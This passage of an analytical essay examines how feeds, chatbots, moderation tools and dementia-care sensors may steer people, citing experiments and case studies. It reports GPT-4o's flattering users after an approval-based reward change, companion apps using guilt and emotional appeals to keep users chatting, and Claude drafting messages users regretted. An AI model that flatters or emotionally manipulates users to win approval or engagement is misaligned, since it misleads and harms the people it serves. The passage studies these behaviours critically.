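The Commission wants TikTok's feed to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok told the Associated Press that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users already had direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

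All three sets of findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply, and only a final decision can bring a fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In a round-up on November 30, the European Commission (2026) still described the newest finding as preliminary. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on the Meta case, calls the legal basis contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic.

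Even final decisions against the companies would not establish whether their feeds steer people, because the Commission only has to decide whether a company adequately assessed and reduced a risk. It does not have to show that anyone's preferences changed, or what a teenager who watched hundreds of sad videos would have watched on a different feed.

### A chatbot update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

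OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Adding predicted user approval to the training signal can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, and the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if training adds the two signals with equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.3 to 1.1, even though the main signal hasn't changed. OpenAI has not published the actual weights it gave these signals.

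OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the flattery. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and chose to release the model, a decision it later called wrong. On the night of April 27 it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began a return to the earlier version that took about 24 hours.

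The episode supports the simulations in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of artificial users, because here the ratings came from real people and the company had not wanted the result. The support is limited because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI wrote that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial individually. It did not publish a test of the ratings alone.

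OpenAI also published no measurements of what users did after reading the flattering answers. Flattery raises users' ratings without necessarily changing what they do, so the episode is stronger evidence that approval can distort a chatbot's behavior than that chatbots steer users. The flattery was obvious enough that users objected within days, but a milder version might have stayed in place much longer, since both the evaluations and the live comparison had favored the update.

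### Attachment to a withdrawn model

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that some people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users were by then choosing the model on a given day.

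In this case, users' attachment helped keep a system in service for six more months. There is no evidence that GPT-4o tried to bring this about, and the outcome can be explained without assuming that it did. A company that wants to avoid complaints and cancellations has more reason to keep a model that users are attached to. If it repeatedly keeps such models and retires others, the models that inspire attachment will stay in service longer, whatever caused the attachment.

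The protests also illustrate how judging a system by how few disruptions occur can favor leaving it alone. But some protesters had ordinary reasons, such as having built work routines around GPT-4o or preferring its style for creative writing, and most people would want a company to restore a product its customers miss. The protests alone don't show how much of the preference for GPT-4o came from its usefulness and how much from a dependence that its warmth had encouraged.

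### Conversations that users rate highly

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, published a study in 2026 that looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers filtered out purely technical exchanges, such as coding help, and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 grade the rest for "disempowerment potential", meaning features that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments they don't really hold, or to actions that conflict with their values. They validated the grades against human labels.

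Suppose a user with vague symptoms fears a rare disease. An answer that mentions the many other possible causes and recommends a doctor counts as having no such potential, and one that confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats counts as severe. The approximate rates were:

| What the conversation could distort | Typical behavior by the chatbot | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Confirms a speculative theory | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
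| Value judgments | Declares a partner "toxic" | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Writes a complete message for the user to send to a partner or relative | 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 1 in 1,300, this sample would still contain about 1,150 of them. Potential for disempowerment appeared in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in almost none about software. It was more common when users were in crisis, were emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it from day to day or treated it as an authority.

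Anthropic also ran this analysis on conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgment or on Claude's advice. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated the conversations favorably.

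A chatbot trained on such ratings would therefore earn more approval for some of the answers most likely to mislead people. Asking users only after they had seen the consequences would help with regretted messages but not with false beliefs, because people who believe something false tend to be grateful for having learned it. This is the problem with judging a system by users' final preferences, and here it appears in data from real users.

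Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not say why. The mix of people using or rating Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. People may also send less feedback about basic mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make other feedback a larger share of the total.

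The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. It relied largely on single conversations, without follow-up or a comparison group, and on the judgment of a model made by the company whose product it studied. The researchers also stress that users usually asked for the kind of answer they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and Claude mostly complied. The conversations are therefore not a good example of a system steering people unprompted, though requested answers can still change what people do.

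### Appeals at goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that play a friend or partner. Many of these apps depend on keeping users engaged, and a user who says goodbye is about to leave. In the 2025 working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. They used a language model to play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye.

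In five of the six apps, including Replika and Character.ai, an average of 37% of replies to a user's goodbye used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. Some complained that the user was leaving already or made the user feel guilty. Others hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

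The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion and got either a neutral or a manipulative reply to their goodbye. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The experiments are stronger evidence than the audit because random assignment shows that the replies caused people to stay.

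The same replies also made participants feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. Developers who judge an app by minutes per conversation would favor such replies, but they might not if they judged it by how many users remain after a year. Participants reported their intentions after a short chat with an unfamiliar companion, so the experiments can't show whether people who have talked to one for months would actually leave.

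Investigators also can't tell from the replies alone why the apps produced them, because different causes could lead to identical words. A developer may have written an instruction to delay departures, training may have rewarded longer conversations, or the model may have picked up the behavior from fiction and everyday chat, in which people often object when someone leaves. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the app's instructions and training records, or would have to change what the tactic achieves and see whether the system adapts. The same is true of feeds, where a stream of similar videos may result from a deliberate business decision or from the ordinary working of a formula that counts viewing time.

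### What users would have done otherwise

The missing comparison is harder to supply than evidence of intent because no document records it. Estimates from logs, like those in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, can be no more accurate than the user model they rely on. For chatbots, Anthropic suggests interviews, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomized trials.

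Companies sometimes already have a comparison between users with and without a safety change. Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin recounts that the review found Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

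One case can't show what would have happened if the feed had included those changes. Comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repeated exposure and, with suitable health data, whether they reduced harm. If TikTok chose the group at random, it has run an experiment that outside auditors can't reproduce with test accounts or donated histories.

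## How moderation changes what people say

Content moderation enforces a platform's rules about what users may post. Operators usually judge it by user reports, detected violations and how many users leave, so it has a stability objective, and experiments on it bear on such objectives more directly than research on clicks does. Part of moderation's stated purpose is also to change what people say, so it matters whether users know about the tools that do this.

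Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, treat a platform and its users as a system to regulate, much as a thermostat regulates a room. A moderator compares properties of the platform, such as the share of harmful posts and the amount of activity, with desired values. It then chooses warnings, removals or bans to reduce

loss = Σ weight of property *j* × (predicted value − desired value)²

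Suppose 6% of posts are harmful, the target is 2%, and activity is at its target of 100. With equal weights, the loss is 4² + 0² = 16. Bans that cut harmful posts to 3% and activity to 95 would raise the loss to 1² + 5² = 26. Warnings that cut harmful posts to 4% and activity to 99 would lower it to 2² + 1² = 5. Including activity in the loss thus keeps the moderator from succeeding by driving users away. But the loss doesn't measure why harmful posts became rarer or which users became less active.

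The framework also penalizes punishments that are out of proportion to the offense, though a moderator can still choose one if it improves the other numbers enough. In simulations, moderators of this kind came closest overall to the desired values and recovered better from surges of harmful content. Field experiments examine how real people respond to tools ranging from public notices to filters that users never see.

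### Posted rules

People who run online communities often worry that rules against harassment will provoke it or scare newcomers away. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) tested this on r/science, a Reddit community with 13.5 million subscribers. The experiment ran for 29 days and covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles, some of which had a message about the rules at the top. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and mentioned that there were 1,200 moderators. Because the study measured rule-breaking by what the moderators removed, they arranged not to know which discussions carried the message.

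The message raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules by 8 percentage points. It also raised the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average. In the month before, moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. If newcomers went from posting 100 comments with 52% removed to posting 170 with 44% removed, removals would rise from 52 to about 75, and acceptable comments would rise from 48 to about 95. Matias notes that total removals may have risen. A manager who counted removals could therefore mistake a successful message for a failure.

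Matias's software could observe only accounts that commented, so the experiment doesn't show whether people wrote differently or different people chose to write.

Messages about good behavior don't always have such effects. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered an imitation news feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, and others encouraged empathy or calm. None of the seven types significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science message may have had an effect because it announced rules that moderators were visibly enforcing, but the two experiments also measured different behavior.

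### Prompts before posting

Platforms can also intervene after someone has written a message but before anyone else sees it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial on Twitter in early 2021. Software scored replies for offensiveness as users tried to send them. Of the 219,052 users who wrote a reply that scored above a set threshold, half saw a prompt that let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

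These users sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, revised 22% and dropped 9%. Over the whole trial they sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20, and their total number of replies did not detectably change. The prompt seems to have discouraged some offensive replies without discouraging conversation. However, people became more likely to send a flagged reply unchanged each time they saw the prompt.

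Before the trial, human labelers judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic, so the software rarely raised false alarms by that standard. But Katsaros and colleagues used the same software to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies, so they would have counted it as an improvement if a user replaced an insult with one that the software missed.

Reddit later tested a tool that lets each community's moderators write their own rules for drafts. A question-and-answer community, for example, can block any post whose title doesn't end in a question mark. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, randomly gave or withheld the tool among 97,616 users in 33 communities. Over the 28 days after each user joined the experiment, the tool had these effects:

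| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |
| Reported posts | −9.4% |
| Posts removed by automatic filters | −34.9% |

The meaning of the fall in reports depends on whether they are counted per submitted post or per surviving post. If the figures are totals per user, reports per submitted post rose by about 4% (0.906 ÷ 0.87), because submissions fell more than reports did, while reports per surviving post fell by about 14% (0.906 ÷ 1.058). The second comparison is probably fairer, since readers can't report a post that a filter removed before they saw it. The remaining posts also received 28.6% more comments, which suggests that the tool improved them. An operator who looked only at the number of reports could not have told whether posts had improved or there were just fewer of them.

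A longer intervention isn't necessarily more effective. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven large Reddit communities helped invite people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with an AI chatbot. The experiment covered 893 people and found no significant change in toxic behavior over the following month.

### Removal, with and without a reason

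Platforms are reluctant to leave harmful posts up for the sake of an experiment, so researchers look for similar posts that the platform happened to treat differently. One such comparison comes from Facebook, where software scored comments for violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one threshold, the software hid it from anyone who had not chosen to view all comments. If it scored above a higher threshold, the software deleted it and warned the author. Comments just above and just below a threshold are much alike, so if their authors then behave differently, the platform's response is the likely cause.

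In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) applied this reasoning to 412 million Facebook comments by American users. First-time offenders who scored just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments in the next week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of them on average. Deletion with a warning reduced the number of comments by about 4.6 and the number hidden or deleted by about 0.12. Over four weeks, the effect on commenting was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on rule-breaking was.

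In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced later violations by other people. It probably did so by removing something they would otherwise have argued about. It can't have worked by warning them, because Facebook gave them no sign that a deleted comment had existed.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behavior. This could be because people whose comments were hidden got no warning, or because comments near the lower threshold were milder. The study's design doesn't separate the two explanations.

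Giving a reason for a removal also seems to affect how users behave afterward. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu's analysis of about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts. Users tended to break fewer rules after a removal, especially if moderators had explained the removal. But this was not an experiment, and the difference could arise because moderators give more explanations to people who seem willing to learn.

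### Reduced visibility without notice

Much offensive material comes close to breaking a platform's rules but doesn't, and platforms commonly use shadowbanning to limit its reach. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two randomized trials of shadowbanning, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network for neighbors who join under their real names.

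In the first, in 2022, the platform hid comments that a member had reported and that its software predicted moderators would remove. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, probably because many people had read them before anyone reported them. Members could choose to see the hidden comments, but they used this option less than 1% of the times it appeared.

The second trial began in November 2023. Software scored posts and comments for toxicity as soon as members wrote them and filtered out those above a threshold, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Over 60 days, members showed no detectable change in how often they visited, how much they posted, how much of what they posted was offensive, or how often they reported posts. The only significant difference among the 13 other measures was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments people saw.

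These results appear to conflict with the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which hiding toxic posts changed users' behavior. The difference may be partly because Nextdoor members saw so little offensive material to begin with. Before the second trial, control group members had viewed an average of 149 posts, of which 0.09 counted as offensive, or about one in 1,700. Even removing nearly all offensive posts would leave most people's experience unchanged.

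The trials also provide little evidence about how authors react to losing an audience. Nextdoor randomized whose feeds it filtered for offensive material, not whose posts it filtered out, so authors in both groups lost the readers whose feeds were filtered and kept the others. The trials do show that seeing less offensive material didn't make people write less of it. The Facebook study is better evidence on authors, and it also found no reaction to hiding.

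On this evidence, quiet demotion changes what people read much more than what they write. It is therefore a poor example of steering people's speech, though it still takes readers away from authors who can't object. Grüning and Katsaros suggest combining demotion with feedback to the author, and note that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to notify authors whose posts they remove or demote.

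When a platform doesn't tell users that it has restricted their posts, they have to guess. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of users who believed a platform had shadowbanned them had inferred it from a drop in engagement, and 42% had checked from a second account. A drop in engagement is weak evidence, because bad timing or a dull subject can also cause it. Users may therefore see a restriction where none exists and avoid subjects that the platform never restricted.

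### Messages rewritten by AI

In March 2026, the gaming platform Roblox began using AI to rewrite players' messages during live chat. It had previously replaced forbidden text with hash marks, which could keep teammates from understanding a message. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which might now reach other players as "Hurry up!".

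The feature first applied to profanity. When the software rephrases a message, it notifies everyone in the chat and shows the sender which words broke the rules. People who keep swearing still face penalties, even if their messages are rephrased. The company hopes to eventually replace the hash marks altogether.

Roblox reports that an earlier experiment with warnings and time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%. Its announcement gives no such results for rewriting messages. The company expects players to learn from seeing acceptable wording, but they might equally learn that they can type what they like and let the software reword it.

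Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* predicted that the feature would be controversial. Unlike removing a message, rewriting it attributes words to the speaker that they didn't choose. Dropping an obscenity from "hurry up" does little harm, but a mistake in a more delicate message could make a player appear to agree to something, or turn a serious complaint into a mild one. Roblox acknowledges that the software won't always rephrase messages perfectly.

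Players can see this steering because of the notice. If Roblox dropped the notice, players couldn't tell that a teammate who seemed polite had been abusive. They would have less reason to report the teammate, and reports could fall without anyone becoming kinder.

### Silence, coded language and false alarms

Moderation can also discourage people from saying things that no rule forbids. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, looked for signs of this in 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They compared each user's posting before and after a removal:

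change = log(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the removed post. They treated a user as likely to be self-censoring if this figure fell below about −1.85, a steeper drop than 95% of users show in an ordinary month. A user who went from 19 posts to 3 would just meet this threshold, since log(3 ÷ 20) is about −1.90.

Users were least likely to withdraw after notices from bots and most likely to after notices from shared accounts that represent a whole moderation team, with notices from individual moderators in between. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people find an impersonal institution more off-putting than a machine. But communities don't assign these notices at random. If bots mostly handle formatting mistakes and teams handle more serious disputes, the seriousness of the disputes might explain the difference. The measure also doesn't separate people who are afraid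 to post from people who have lost interest.

Other users keep talking but change their vocabulary. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes "algospeak", wording used to get past automated filters, such as "unalive" for kill or suicide and "seggs" for sex. Some of these users are discussing sensitive subjects in good faith, and others are evading rules that protect people. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) found that players whose messages the filter had caught went on to change their wording in increasingly elaborate ways. A fall in detected violations can therefore mean that people have learned what the filter misses.

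Filters also flag messages that break no rule. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) finds that AI models used to label toxicity too often flag comments that address someone as "you". People often say "you" in replies, so the models exaggerated how toxic conversations became as replies accumulated. When the researchers had second-person comments rewritten without the direct address, the exaggeration shrank by 67% for Anthropic's Haiku model and by 73% for its Sonnet model. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the exaggeration worse.

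A platform that relied on such labels would tend to penalize argument as well as abuse, and might flag someone who was telling a harasser to stop. Classifiers can also struggle with dialects, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note in their Facebook study. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages in a standard dialect and 3% in a minority one. Someone who writes 100 messages a month would be wrongly flagged once a month on average in the standard dialect and three times in the minority one. If false alarms make people withdraw, speakers of the minority dialect would withdraw more, and the filter's overall error rate would fall because they were posting less. The same arithmetic applies to the video service that lost its least predictable users, although none of these studies measured this effect for dialects.

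### Who gains a voice?

Abuse also silences people, and defenders of moderation argue that moderation lets members speak who would otherwise be driven out. Instagram's founder justified automatic comment filtering partly by saying that toxic comments discourage people from expressing themselves. On this view, an account of how moderation affects speech is incomplete if it counts only what moderation suppresses.

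The r/science experiment supports the argument, since newcomers commented much more when they could see the rules. It doesn't show that the additional commenters had been afraid of abuse. The message listing the rules also said that jokes and off-topic remarks would be removed, so some people may have wanted a more serious discussion.

The Nextdoor trials tested the argument for hiding offensive posts without telling the people who wrote them. If those posts had been keeping members quiet, hiding them should have led to more posts and comments, but it did not. The benefit might still go to a few people who are often targeted. Grüning and Katsaros compared members by how often they visited, how much they posted and how much offensive material they had seen, but not by whether anyone had attacked them. A large gain for a few targets could go unnoticed in an average over 50,000 people.

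A second part of the defense is that posted rules are open, so people can follow them, argue for different ones or go elsewhere. Twitter's prompt and Roblox's notice are partly open in this way, because they tell users that software has flagged their words, though not exactly how it decided. Platforms that demote content without notice don't tell users even that it was flagged.

Operators have a good reason to keep the details of a filter private, since people who learn that it has caught them can reword the message. This is a weaker reason to hide a restriction from the post's author, particularly when the post broke no rule. The Facebook results also suggest that secrecy has a drawback for the operator, because the authors who changed their behavior were the ones who got a warning.

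### Why reports fall

The number of reports depends on how many people are present, how much abuse they see and how often they report it:

reports = members × abusive messages seen per member × share reported

In an invented community of 1,000 people, members see an average of two abusive messages a month and report a tenth of them. A small group of 200 members is the main target and sees five such messages each, while the rest see 1.25. Three quite different changes would halve the number of reports:

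| | Members | Abusive messages seen per member | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Abuse halves | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| People lose faith in reporting | 1,000 | 2 | 5% | 100 |
| The 200 main targets leave | 800 | 1.25 | 10% | 100 |

Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, surveyed 98 video game players and interviewed 19. Players reported others partly for revenge and partly to improve the community, but often doubted that a report would achieve either. Their confidence depended on the developer's reputation, whether they could see what happened to reports, and how well the system matched the community's standards. The sample is too small to estimate how much abuse goes unreported, but the players' doubts show why a developer who ignores reports may eventually receive fewer.

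Checking a random sample of messages would expose this case, because the abuse would still be there. It would help less in the last case, where the abuse members see has also halved, from 2,000 messages to 1,000. An operator who compared only reports and abusive messages could not distinguish the departure of the main targets from a successful campaign against abuse. The operator would also have to find out who had left and ask them why.

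## Care settings: what has been deployed and what has been reported

People with dementia may not remember what happened or may lack the words to describe it, so a care home often can't ask residents why they have gone quiet, as a platform can ask users why they have stopped reporting abuse. Staff have always had to judge such residents by their behavior, and they now use sensors and software for part of the monitoring.

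### Systems in use

The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance of September 29, 2026, describes systems that English care providers already use. Acoustic monitors let staff make fewer of the night rounds that can disturb residents' sleep. Other sensors follow movement, switch on a light when someone gets up, track pulse, breathing and temperature, or detect changes in gait that may be a sign of growing frailty. Pain assessment software analyzes a person's face, then a carer records how the person moves and sounds, and the software calculates a pain score. The Department also lists chatbots, but notes that many providers are still exploring AI and have not adopted any.

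*Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research* (Ko and Cho, 2026) describes chatbots that offer people with dementia company and mental stimulation, and other programs that summarize a patient's history for carers. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* (Kropf, 2025) reports that the most common companion robot in dementia care is Paro, a robotic seal. Newer robots can talk and move around by themselves, and one called MARIO plays music and helps people keep in touch with relatives. Kropf considers such robots suitable mainly for early dementia, since they need a person who can respond to them.

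*Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* (Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi, 2022) describes a National Health Service system that monitors people with dementia or milder impairment in their own homes. It grew to cover over 600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Motion sensors and smart plugs record daily routines, and a clinical team works through a ranked list of alerts. If the software detects signs of a urinary infection, it doesn't order treatment, but the team suggests a visit to the doctor.

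Some care homes give residents a tag or bracelet that shows staff where they are. In a review of 48 studies, *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2025) note that people with dementia may forget, remove or resist wearable devices. Designers have responded by building sensors into socks and shirts, or by putting them in the room, where they need no cooperation from residents. This solves a practical problem, but taking off a bracelet is one of the few ways someone who can't argue can refuse to be monitored.

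### How a system predicts agitation

Agitation in dementia includes pacing, rocking, shouting, throwing things and hitting. *A Novel Multimodal System to Predict Agitation in People with Dementia*, by Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2024), describes a system for recognizing agitation on two units of a Canadian psychiatric hospital. They note that episodes often happen while staff are giving care, and that clinicians believe the episodes express real or perceived unmet needs.

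The system collects data from a wristband and cameras. The wristband measures movement, pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. Software divides these signals into one-minute windows and calculates about 150 features from each. The cameras film the common areas, and a second program represents each person as a moving skeleton. It measures distances and angles between joints, so a change in the distance between torso and feet can indicate a kick.

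Training also requires labels, the correct answers that the model learns to reproduce. Nurses provide these by noting when each episode began and ended. They may write their notes late, so the researchers use the video to correct the times. The wristband model classifies the patient as calm or agitated in a given minute, and the system notifies staff when it detects agitation. A psychiatrist reviews the episodes that the cameras detect, and the confirmed ones become training data for the next version.

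In the pilot, three patients wore the wristband on three days each and had six episodes in total. The best model for each patient classified 90–99% of the test minutes correctly and found nearly all the agitated ones. But Badawi and colleagues split each patient's data at random into training and test sets, which can put neighboring minutes of the same episode in both. The model may therefore have recognized episodes from its training data. They acknowledge that their models may fit these patients' data too closely and plan to recruit more people.

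Accuracy is also a poor measure when episodes are rare. Each patient had 20–32 minutes of labeled agitation and 560–581 minutes of normal behavior, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been correct about 95% of the time. One model tested on all three patients together was 93% accurate but detected only 37% of the agitated minutes.

The pilot is best known for its early warnings. Badawi and colleagues report changes in the signals "at least six minutes" before an episode, while GOLTC's *AI for Agitation* (2025), a webinar announcement from a long-term care network, gives the figure as "up to six minutes". The researchers found these changes by reviewing the recordings and marking them by hand, already knowing when each episode occurred. The models they tested recognized agitation as it happened, and they planned to work on automatic prediction later. To show that the warnings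 are useful, they would also have to count how often the same changes occur without an episode. If a patient's pulse showed such a change 20 times a day and agitation followed once, staff would get 19 false alarms.

Longer studies have produced more modest results. Khan, Sooriyakumaran and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking agitation in people living with dementia in a care environment*, followed 20 people on a dementia unit over two years and tried to identify the eight-hour nursing shifts in which each was agitated. Their best model scored 0.779 on a standard measure, which means that, given one shift with agitation and one without, it would rank the first as more likely to contain agitation about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Abedi and Chu (2025), in *Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia*, use sensor data from one six-hour period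 at home to predict agitation in the next. From such a forecast, a relative could know to be attentive that evening, but not what is going to be wrong.

### Do residents benefit?

There is little evidence on using AI to detect dementia symptoms, and even less on whether detection helps. *Using Artificial Intelligence–Based Technologies for the Early Detection* (Fernandes et al., 2025), a review of AI for the behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia, found 12 eligible studies among 3,670 screened articles. One was a randomized trial, three followed a single patient each, and another had no patients and asked staff and a family member for their views on the idea. None examined what nurses do with the technology or what skills they need. Fernandes calls for research on long-term effects and quality of life, since detection helps a resident only if someone responds.

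The evidence on safety mostly concerns sensors that detect when someone falls, gets out of bed or leaves the building. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (2025) cites false-alarm rates of 32% for a mattress sensor on a geriatric ward and over 50% for radar in nursing homes. It mentions preliminary results in which sensors halved the number of falls, but finds that existing studies are too small or don't measure patient outcomes.

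The Department's guidance links to a provider case study reporting that Hartland House, a care home, cut falls by 84% with a lamp that contains an optical sensor. The case study covers only one home and was not a trial. Homes tend to buy such equipment after an unusually high number of falls, when the number would probably have dropped anyway.

The number of falls also depends on how much residents walk. Suppose a home's residents have 25 falls in 5,000 hours of walking one year and 4 falls in 800 hours the next. Falls have dropped by 84%, but so has walking, and the rate is still 5 falls per 1,000 hours. Nothing suggests that this happened at Hartland House. A home could rule it out by reporting both how often its residents fall and how much they walk.

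Kropf cites many studies as confirming that the companion robot Paro has a positive effect on people with dementia. Research on the more capable talking robots has grown only in recent years. Even when a calming effect is well supported, whether it helps a resident depends on why they are distressed. A robot that soothes a lonely resident has at least partly met a need, but one that soothes a resident with a broken hip may delay treatment. A trial could address this by checking participants for pain and by comparing the robot with a soft toy and with an equal amount of human company.

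### A resident who walks between floors

In *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care*, Liougas and Grigorovich describe Robert Jenkins, an 83-year-old resident with moderate dementia. He is a composite character based on the findings of a larger research project. Jenkins often wanders to other floors, so staff have trouble finding him for medication or activities. The home introduces location tags. It also wants to measure how long residents spend in places like the garden and to develop software that predicts falls.

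Jenkins can't give informed consent, so the home asks his daughter, who gladly agrees. At first he seems to like the device, which looks like a watch. After a few days he starts sliding it off. Later he turns away, shakes his head, clasps his hands and breathes fast when staff try to put it on. The staff feel they have to make him wear it, because his daughter consented and the home has told them it matters for safety. They fasten it to his ankle, where he is less likely to notice it.

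If the home judged the system by how many residents wore their tags, it would count this as a success. The refusals would stop, and Jenkins's objection would not appear in the record. The staff in this story choose the ankle because it hides the device, though there can be a good technical reason to use it. Kadem and colleagues cite evidence that ankle sensors count slow walkers' steps better than wrist sensors do.

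The tag could also give Jenkins more freedom, because staff who can find him in a minute have less reason to stop him from leaving his floor. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* points out that carers who learn what a person is doing may either help with it or stop it, and that sensors support autonomy best when they replace something more restrictive, such as physical restraint.

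A composite can't show how often such things happen, but the project behind it found that staff got little training and were unsure what to do when residents refused. Liougas and Grigorovich want homes to check consent repeatedly and make a new decision if a resident keeps refusing. Hine and colleagues likewise regard apparent dissent as a sign that monitoring may no longer be appropriate. They add that people become less aware of passive monitoring over time, so a resident who doesn't protest may have forgotten the sensors.

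### Cameras on psychiatric wards

The hospital's research ethics board took about six months to approve Badawi and colleagues' study, and filming patients, staff and visitors on in-patient units was a major difficulty. The researchers agreed to film only common areas, record no sound, blur faces and delete the video once they had labeled the episodes. Substitute decision-makers, usually relatives, gave consent for the patients.

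These limits protect privacy but don't give patients a way to refuse. A patient could push the wristband away, although a nurse would come back and try again later. A patient who objects to a camera can only leave the room, even if the hospital is open about the filming.

Opinions differ on how much filming is justified. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* accepts video for short periods when patients may harm themselves but calls long-term video monitoring problematic. It also notes that acceptance of surveillance on psychiatric units varies between countries and cultures.

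Cameras can also produce evidence in a patient's favor. The Canadian system saves the five minutes before and after each episode so that staff can look for triggers. A nurse's note may record only that a patient struck an aide, while the video might show that the aide had grabbed the patient's arm from behind.

### How steering could enter

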